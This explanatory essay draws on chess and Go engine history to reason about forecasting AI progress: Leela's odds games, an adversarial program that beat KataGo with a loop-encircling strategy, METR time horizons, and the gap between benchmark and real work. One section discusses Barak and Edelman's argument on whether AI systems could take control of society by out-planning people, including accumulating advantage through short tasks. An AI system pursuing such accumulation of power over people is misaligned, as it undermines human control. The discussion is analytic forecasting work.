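In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half of 30 consecutive blitz games against a version of Leela that gives up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent at 3+0 against the International Masters and a grandmaster who tried, so Kaufman added one second a move. International Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at 3+1. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize with a total score of 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. The next best score was Felix Xie's 25–32.

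In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, objected that blitz proves little because players so easily overlook something simple, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time controls. He used blitz because titled players won't play long games for small prizes and because cheating is harder to detect in long games. The objection is fair, and the blitz results don't measure the gap in slow chess. But a year or two earlier, few people would have expected grandmasters to need several days to beat, at any speed, an engine playing without its queen.

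### Playing for human mistakes

A normal engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. If it starts without a knight, it therefore rates almost every move as losing and has no good basis for choosing positions that are harder for its opponent to play. Leela's odds networks learned from games between Leela and an engine that imitated strong human play. They choose the moves that give the best chance of a win or a draw against a person, even if a perfect opponent would refute them.

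Brunetti (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, questioned this approach in a losing position for Black. Black could either give up a rook or keep it and allow a forced checkmate that began with a White sacrifice. Brunetti preferred to give up the rook, since the other move also loses quickly and allows immediate checkmate. Kaufman disagreed because White would certainly take the rook but might well miss the checkmate. He argued that a 1 percent chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001 percent chance.

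Leela also avoids exchanging pieces when it is behind, which Nakamura complained about during his rook-odds match. As Kaufman puts it, being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. Avoiding exchanges keeps the position complicated, which gives people more chances to go wrong. They lose some games through a single blunder, and in others they make several small errors and are slowly outplayed.

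In the queen-for-knight games, Leela often aimed for a closed position in which its opponent couldn't see how to win without giving material back. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average. People used a similar approach against engines in the 1990s, locking the pawns because engines played closed positions badly.

The old method of locking the pawns and waiting still works for getting draws. In July 2025, Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2080, played 14 blitz games against Leela, which started without one of its rooks. He lost nine and drew five. In one draw he locked the pawns and then mostly moved his king between two squares, while Leela moved its pieces around behind its own pawns until the game ended on move 125. This is close to what Bengtson did to Crafty in the 1990s, except that Restrepo was a rook ahead and still had no way to win.

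Odds games measure how well an engine beats people from a bad position, which is a different skill from playing the objectively best move. Leela's odds networks can be weaker at tactics than its normal ones and sometimes fail to win a won endgame, but Kaufman reports that they do far better at odds than any normal engine, at least against programs trained to play like people. Part of the growth in the handicap since 2020 therefore comes from learning how people make mistakes, though we can't say how much.

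### A blind spot in Go programs

In the board game Go, by contrast, people learned to beat a program far stronger than any of them. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent can't fill.

In 2022 a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They kept KataGo fixed and let their program play it over and over. One of the strategies it found works like this:

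1. The attacker builds a small living group in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a closed loop.
2. The attacker slowly surrounds the loop from outside, often playing elsewhere on the board in between.
3. KataGo has several chances to rescue the loop but treats it as safe. By the time its score falls, it can no longer save the stones, and the loss usually decides the game.

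The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, which was playing well above the level of the best humans, yet it lost to ordinary amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned its strategy by studying its games. In early 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. Like Kramnik in 2002, the team had the advantage of practising against a program that didn't change.

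KataGo still lost about 72 percent of its games to the attacking program when it examined 10 million positions a move, thousands of times more than in the original test, so the horizon effect doesn't explain this weakness well. The error was in the neural network's evaluation, which also guides the search. If the network rates a loop as safe, the search spends little time on the moves that attack it.

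The closest parallel in chess is X3D Fritz's failure to push the pawns in front of its king. But people had written Fritz's evaluation, so ChessBase could see what to correct. KataGo learned its evaluation by playing against itself, and because neither copy attacked loops, neither learned to defend them.

KataGo's developers added loop positions to its training, and it became much better at resisting the original attack. In 2024 a team that included Pelrine and Gleave tested this defence and two others. For one, they repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo against it. For the other, they replaced the network with a different design, in case the old one was miscounting the empty points around a loop. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three versions, mostly with variations on the loop.

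No comparable strategy is known against a leading chess engine. One reason may be that Stockfish looks at nearly every legal move at least briefly, so it is harder to trick into overlooking a capture. That is only a guess, and it would not apply to Leela, which searches much as KataGo does. Another possible reason is that a loop can enclose a large part of a Go board, while most decisive threats in chess involve a few pieces. The Go result means that years without a human win don't prove an engine has no such weakness.

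### Do people still improve an engine's play?

People can also try to help an engine. In June 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a six-game match in León, Spain, in which each had an hour per game and could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers shortly before. Much of Kasparov's advantage disappeared when both players could check their tactics with an engine.

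For several years, a person working with an engine was stronger than either alone. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and programs, and two American amateurs using ordinary computers won it ahead of teams with grandmasters. They were good at running engines, comparing their suggestions, and choosing which lines to analyze longer. Around the same time, Arno Nickel beat Hydra at correspondence chess. Engines then got better at selecting which lines to search. In a 2017 tournament with similar rules, an engine finished first, and the best human-assisted player came third.

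Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, still gives people the best chance to contribute. Its international federation permits engines, and nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. These draws don't show whether human advice helps a little or not at all. Strong engines with days to think rarely lose to each other from the normal starting position, so a slightly better move almost never changes the result.

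Fortresses are one place where a person might still help, by telling the engine that a line it scores at +7 is a draw. A player can also steer toward openings where the engines' scores are least reliable. Measuring how much this advice helps would take many games between an engine alone and the same engine with a human adviser, on equal hardware and from unbalanced openings that don't all end in draws. The 2017 tournament was a single event with different computers and operators, so it's weak evidence of how much human advice still helped.

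## What chess can tell forecasters about where human advantages end

People have made forecasts about computer chess for almost as long as there have been chess programs, so we can check which kinds of forecast worked. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in a November 1957 talk to operations researchers, published in 1958, that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. They had recently written a program that proved theorems in logic by copying the shortcuts people use, and they expected the same approach to work in chess. This was a type B approach in Shannon's terms, and such approaches fell behind in the 1970s. The prediction came true in 1997, 29 years late.

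David Levy's bet grew out of a similar prediction. At a conference in Edinburgh in 1968, Levy beat John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet that none would. Donald Michie and others later joined McCarthy's side. Levy knew how weak the programs of 1968 were, which was enough to be right about the next ten years but not to predict when he would lose. After winning the bet in 1978, he said that his opponent had been much stronger than he would have thought possible in 1968, and he offered a prize to the first program that could beat him. Deep Thought won the prize in 1989 by beating him 4–0.

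Other sceptics made worse forecasts. In 1976 the psychologist Eliot Hearst, himself a strong player, wrote that current programs could win a game against a master only through a freak blunder, perhaps if the master was drunk and playing 50 games at once. Chess 4.7 beat Levy in a tournament game two years later. When a journalist asked Kasparov in 1988 whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, he said "no way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen that November.

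### Extending the trend

The most successful forecasts extended a measured trend. The table uses the approximate ratings of four leading programs in games against people, mostly on the US scale. The last column shows when a straight line from the 1967 program through each later one reaches 2,800, about Kasparov's level.

| Program | Year | Rating | Points gained per year since 1967 | Year the line reaches 2,800 |
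|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack | 1967 | 1,500 | | |
| Chess 4.7 | 1978 | 2,050 | 50 | 1993 |
| Belle | 1983 | 2,250 | 47 | 1995 |
| Deep Thought | 1989 | 2,550 | 48 | 1994 |

US ratings ran somewhat higher than FIDE's, so the line should have been extended a little higher, which would move the dates a year or two later. Someone who drew it in 1978, when Levy had just won his bet, would have been off by about three years. Around 1990, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar extrapolation and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000.

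Deep Thought's designers, several of whom went on to build Deep Blue, predicted playing strength by extrapolating from search speed. In a 1990 Scientific American article, they described plans for a machine that would examine a billion positions a second. If playing strength kept rising with speed as it had so far, the new machine would be rated about 800 points above Deep Thought and 600 above Kasparov. They thought it might beat him as early as 1992.

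Their predicted date was five years early, partly because the machine took longer to build than they had hoped. They also overestimated how much speed would help. Going from 700,000 positions a second to a billion takes about ten and a half doublings, so they were counting on roughly 77 rating points per doubling. In 1997 Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second, seven and a half doublings more than Deep Thought. At 77 points per doubling, it would have been almost 400 points stronger than Kasparov and scored about 90 percent. It scored 58 percent, which suggests a gain of about 33 points per doubling, and some of that gain came from its better evaluation function.

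Both kinds of extrapolation were far closer than Simon and Newell's prediction, partly because they covered a shorter period. Unlike Simon and Newell, the later forecasters had ratings for programs and people on the same scale, so they could see how much of the gap was left. The main cause of the improvement was faster computers, and that trend was fairly predictable. Simon and Newell were judging how promising an idea looked, and in 1957 they had no series of results to check that judgement against.

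Forecasters can use a trend in ratings to estimate when engines will match people in the average game. They couldn't have used it to predict that Kramnik would still win two games against a commercial program in 2002, or that Ponomariov would win one in 2005. People's advantage disappeared over about 17 years, from Larsen's loss to Ponomariov's win, so a single date in the middle of that period leaves out most of what happened.

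### The proposed lesson

Two separate claims about AI are often drawn from this history.

The claim is that human advantages disappear first in tasks with little time and last in tasks with a lot of it. Chess engines caught up with humans in blitz years before they did in slow games.

The displacement claim is that a machine that performs well over short spans can beat people's long-term planning before it can plan that far ahead itself. Deep Fritz did this to Kramnik in 2006, and Irving's kalah program did something similar.

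Either claim could be true without the other. Engines might have overtaken people in fast games first and then needed to search 60 plies to win slow ones, or short searches might have beaten long plans at every time limit at once. The displacement claim matters more for forecasting because it means that people could lose their advantage in long projects even to an AI system that can't plan one.

Chess supplied several things that made displacement easier:

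- **Exact rules.** An engine knows every legal move and exactly what it does. Nobody can respond to a lost position by inventing a new piece.
- **A perfect simulator.** The engine can try a line, take it back and try another one, billions of times, at no cost. The simulated game behaves just like the real one.
- **A clear result.** Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so programmers can tell after a few thousand games whether a change helped.
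- **Intermediate signals.** Material, open files and king safety say something about who will win long before the end.

Intermediate signals, the scores engines give to unfinished games, did the most to make short searches work, but they also failed when anti-computer play succeeded. When X3D Fritz lost a game to Kasparov in 2003, it had the rules, the simulator and a clear final result to aim for, but its scoring didn't reward the right pawn move.

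### A game designed to resist computers

After Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, the computer engineer Omar Syed set out to create a game that would be easy for people to learn and hard for computers to play well. He and his son Aamir designed Arimaa, and Syed offered $10,000 for a program on ordinary hardware that could beat three strong human players before 2020. The annual contest began in 2004.

Arimaa uses a chess board and chess pieces renamed after animals. Each player arranges sixteen pieces on the two nearest rows in any order, so there are no standard openings to memorise. A turn consists of up to four steps, which the player can divide among several pieces. Stronger pieces can push or pull weaker enemy pieces, and a piece on one of four trap squares is removed unless a friendly piece stands next to it. A player wins by getting a rabbit, the weakest piece, to the far side of the board.

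Arimaa is hard to search because a player can take up to four steps per turn. An average position has about 17,000 possible turns, compared with 35 moves in chess. Searching every line two turns deep means examining about 300 million positions, enough to search more than five plies in chess. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, searching three turns ahead takes about as many positions. A typical game lasts around 90 turns.

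People won every Arimaa match against computers for eleven years, until David Wu's program Sharp won 7–2 in 2015. Wu, who later wrote the Go program KataGo, had used records of expert games to teach Sharp which turns were worth considering. This let it discard most of the 17,000 or so possible turns early and search the rest more deeply, though it still saw only a small part of the game ahead.

Computers won at Arimaa, a game designed to defeat search, 18 years after Deep Blue's win at chess. We shouldn't read too much into that gap, since Arimaa didn't exist for the first few of those years and only a handful of hobbyists ever worked on it, with nothing like IBM's budget. The case does support the claim about displacement, because the winning program gained more from selecting moves better than from looking far ahead. But like chess, Arimaa has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear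 result. It lacks only the small number of choices, so it isn't evidence about areas of life that lack the other features.

### The objection from chaos

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then computer scientists at Harvard, argued in a 2022 essay that real long-term strategy differs from chess in a way that favours people. They were criticising the idea that AI systems could take control of society by out-planning humanity. Their argument goes roughly like this:

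1. Real settings with many people in them are chaotic, in the loose sense that small differences grow until nobody can predict the outcome.
2. Skill helps a great deal with predictions over a middle range. Beyond that range, the best forecaster does hardly better than a simple rule of thumb.
3. An AI system's superior skill is therefore worth most in work that someone can judge when it's finished, such as software or a bridge design. It is worth much less in running a company or a country for ten years.
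4. So the competition to think about is between an AI system with long-term plans and people who have AI tools for the short-term work. Barak and Edelman expect the people to hold their own.

To illustrate this, they compare a firm that has an AI chief executive with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They think the AI engineers would make an enormous difference and the AI chief executive little or none. They cite two pieces of evidence. Weather forecasts lose their advantage over simple averages as the date gets further away. Among Swedish men who took army entrance tests, chief executives and politicians scored lower than people in lower-paid occupations such as medicine and engineering.

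They also argue that it's hard to train AI systems on long tasks. Suppose a system gets its reward only at the end, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end. It gets through 20 steps 36 percent of the time but through 100 steps only 0.6 percent of the time, so it has very little to learn from. AlphaZero escaped this problem in chess because the legal moves are few and it could go back to any position and try again, which a system running a real company can't do.

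Winning a chess game is a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition. Kasparov's 80-ply plan against X3D Fritz took an afternoon, so engines overcoming such plans doesn't directly contradict their argument.

### Replies to the objection

One of several objections critics raised to the essay is that advantages can build up even when the future is unpredictable. Nobody can say what the economy will look like in 30 years, but a firm that adds a little more capital and better technology each year will probably still be ahead. Barak answered that the predictable part of the future tends to follow simple trends, which people can also see.

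The Swedish scores are weak evidence about how useful reasoning ability is to chief executives. Boards also choose them for persuasiveness, ambition and connections, and a group chosen for several qualities will have a lower average on each than a group chosen for that quality alone. The scores could look like this even if reasoning ability were very useful. They also provide no evidence about ability far outside the human range.

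Weather forecasts become less useful the further ahead they are made, but meteorologists have extended the useful range by about one day per decade. How far ahead skill helps therefore depends on how much skill forecasters have.

A more serious reply is that a system may not need long plans. If it's better at short tasks such as writing software, finding security holes or designing products, it can win at one after another and end up in a strong position without having planned to. This applies the claim about displacement to the economy. Barak and Edelman would answer that people with the same short-term tools can do this too. That is fair if people do have the same tools and can direct them without slowing them down.

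Chess gives some reason to doubt the last condition. People working with engines were stronger than engines alone for several years, but Barak and Edelman themselves suggest in a footnote that the human had become superfluous by the time of AlphaZero. One critic asked more generally when a person with an AI adviser becomes an AI with a human attached. However, being trusted doesn't help a player win at chess, whereas a company with a person in charge may find it easier to raise money and sign contracts than one without, even if its decisions are slightly worse.

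The disagreement is about how much room there is above human performance in long-term strategy. Chess turned out to have a lot. If business and politics have almost none, machines couldn't outperform people by much there. Chess can't settle the question because, unlike business and politics, it has no chance events.

### Short and long budgets in research

In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published RE-Bench, a test that compares people and AI agents on the same work at different time limits. It had seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster or improving a small model's performance. More than 60 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

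Given two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. Given 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. As in 1990s chess, extra time helped people more than it helped machines.

METR built the longer time budgets, including the 32-hour one, by combining several shorter attempts and keeping the best result. The 32-hour comparison therefore measured how much people gained from a few fresh tries, not what one person could do with four days on a problem. If people gain even more from four uninterrupted days, RE-Bench understated their advantage.

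These results are now two years old. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimization tasks. The human lead at longer time budgets on this kind of task therefore lasted about two years or less, while the gap between blitz and slow games in chess lasted four to ten years.

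### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon, the main measure METR uses to report progress, which is unrelated to the horizon effect in chess. METR times skilled people on each task, has an AI agent try the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 percent horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

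The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula. If h is the 50 percent horizon and t is the time the task takes a person, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k says how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks and 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks. Then k is about 0.86, and the agent should succeed on about 23 percent of 20-hour tasks. The task plays the part of a chess opponent, and the time it takes a person plays the part of the opponent's rating.

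Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour.

The number is easy to confuse with other amounts of time, including an engine's search depth:

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
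|---|---|---|
| Search depth | How far ahead an engine looks before it scores a position | 17–18 plies for Deep Fritz in 2006 |
| Thinking time | How long a player has for the game | Two hours each in a slow game |
| Running time | How long an AI agent takes to do a task | Usually several times less than a person |
| Time horizon | How long a person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time | 27 hours |

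Search depth describes how an engine works and can be read off the program, while a time horizon describes an agent's results. An agent with a 27-hour horizon doesn't look 27 hours ahead, and it may have no fixed search depth. So we can't compare 27 hours with 18 plies, or say that AI agents now search far enough ahead to plan a working week.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several more limits. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knows the code would be much faster. The tasks are self-contained, so solving a thousand one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but it always succeeded on a third of the tasks around that length, always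 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The figures are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent under every change to the analysis. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the times were unusually fast or slow, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

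### The chess version of a time horizon

We can approximate METR's measure in chess by defining an engine's horizon as the longest time limit at which it still scores half the points against a given player. Against Anand in 1998, Rebel scored 75 percent in the 15-minute games and 25 percent in the slow ones, so its horizon was somewhere between 15 minutes and about three hours. That estimate is rough because each score comes from only two games. Eight years later, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in slow games, and none of the longer time limits in normal use would have saved him. Over those years, the engines' horizon grew from less than the length of a slow game to no practical limit, while their search got only several plies deeper.

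The earlier illustration of blitz and slow games shows how this can happen. In it, people gain 109 rating points for each doubling of their thinking time, and engines gain 60. Each doubling then helps people by 49 points more than it helps engines, so an engine that improves by 49 points doubles the time limit at which it is level with people. But people gain less in slow games, perhaps 75 points per doubling. There, each doubling helps them by only 15 points more than it helps the engine, so the same 49-point improvement multiplies that time limit nearly tenfold. If people's gain fell to 60 points, an engine that was level with them at one time limit would be level at every longer one.

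Steady progress in strength can produce a time horizon that grows slowly for years and then rises sharply. Whether this happens depends on how much people gain from extra time when they already have a lot. In chess, they gain less and less. That may be less true of research, where people can use the extra days to run experiments and learn from them, rather than only think as chess players do.

### Do people have a horizon?

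The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario AI 2027, expects horizons to grow faster and faster for a different reason. Its *Beyond The Last Horizon* starts from the observation that people don't seem to have horizons in the way AI systems do. Programmers are good or bad at short and long programs alike. When METR gave people a hard task, more time usually helped them, but AI agents given a task beyond their horizon stopped improving however long they had.

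The post attributes the difference to training. AI companies train models mostly on short tasks, such as predicting the next word or solving a small coding problem, because those are cheap and easy to grade. They can't have a model practise founding a company a billion times. People have had years of practice at long tasks, evolution prepared them for such tasks, and they learn from far fewer examples than models do.

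People also complete 20-year projects without any skill specific to that length of time. They split the work into stages, do one at a time, and change course when something fails. According to the post, once AI systems can do this, going from a one-year horizon to a 100,000-year horizon should take fewer new skills than going from one second to one day. In that case, horizons would grow faster than exponentially.

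Chess engines became strong over long games by searching again at every move and scoring positions well enough, without dividing the game into stages or setting goals. This suggests that systems might also complete long projects by repeatedly making good short-term choices. They would need early signs of whether the project is going well. Software projects often provide them, since developers can check whether a program runs and passes its tests, but a search for a new research direction may give no useful sign for a year.

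The chess forecasters also knew what level an engine had to reach to match the best human, because Kasparov had a rating. AI forecasters have no equivalent benchmark. By METR's formal definition, the people in its experiments had a horizon of only about an hour, because they tended to give up on longer tasks. One of the AI Futures Project's experts guessed that an AI would need a horizon of about six weeks to equal human programmers, with a range of 16 to 4,000 hours. Eli Lifland, the project's in-house forecaster, put the upper end of his range at 1,200 years, because he wasn't sure that success on METR's tasks carries over to real work.

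Because the doubling time is short, even these wide ranges amount to a difference of a few years if the trend continues. Going from 16 hours to 4,000 takes eight doublings, or 29 months at 3.6 months each. Even 1,200 years of full-time work is only about 16 doublings beyond 27 hours, or five years. Whether the trend continues and whether the scale measures the right thing matter more than the exact endpoint.

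Forecasts of the trend have tended to be too slow. METR's first estimate of the doubling time was seven months. The AI Futures Project later lowered its own from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year. By March, when a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra already thought this prediction much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original prediction. But if 12 hours in February had doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon would have passed 70 hours by November, so the old and new sets of tasks probably don't give comparable numbers. The Deep Thought team had the same kind of problem when it applied a slope measured under one set of conditions to Kasparov.

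### Benchmark tasks and real work

Benchmarks such as METR's share several features with chess. The task is well specified, an agent can run its code as many times as needed, and a program checks the answer. Real work often lacks these features, and AI agents do worse on it.

OpenAI has published success rates for its internal research tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. If these tasks were like METR's, a horizon of 27 hours would imply a success rate much higher than 46 percent on tasks this short.

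*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's September figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes. From June to October, the internal horizon also grew much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks had predicted.

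Part of this gap may come from the data. Some requests inside a company are vague, and some may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate at every length, whereas most of METR's tasks have a known solution. Still, a gap of 30 or 40 times is too large to ignore, and it is in the direction we would expect from chess. Engines rated on games against other engines also looked stronger than they were against a grandmaster who aimed for positions with locked pawns, because the rating games didn't include the hard cases.

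Tasks without a clear result are harder still. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Neither task has to take long. Grading an argument takes a person minutes, well within a 27-hour horizon, so length can't explain the human lead there.

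Task length alone may not predict the order in which people lose their lead to machines. In chess, short games and easily scored positions went together, since an engine could find nearly everything that mattered in blitz by counting material a few plies ahead. In research, a short task can be hard to score. Forecasters who look only at length would expect people to lose their lead in grading arguments long before they lose it in writing large programs. But engineers have already used agents to rewrite programs of half a million lines in days, because they could check the new program against the old one.

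The way people and AI now share research at OpenAI fits Barak and Edelman's division fairly well, with AI doing the work that someone can check and people choosing the direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, as long as a person directed them. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

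It doesn't show that they are right about why. People may be keeping these decisions because AI systems can't improve on their judgement, because nobody has found a way to train for it, or because the company wants people in charge whatever the systems can do. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If training is the obstacle, people's lead could disappear quickly once someone finds an early signal of a good research direction, much as Fritz stopped shuffling its pieces when ChessBase gave it a score for well-placed ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were already improving on tasks that are hard to score, but without a clean score it is hard to say how fast.
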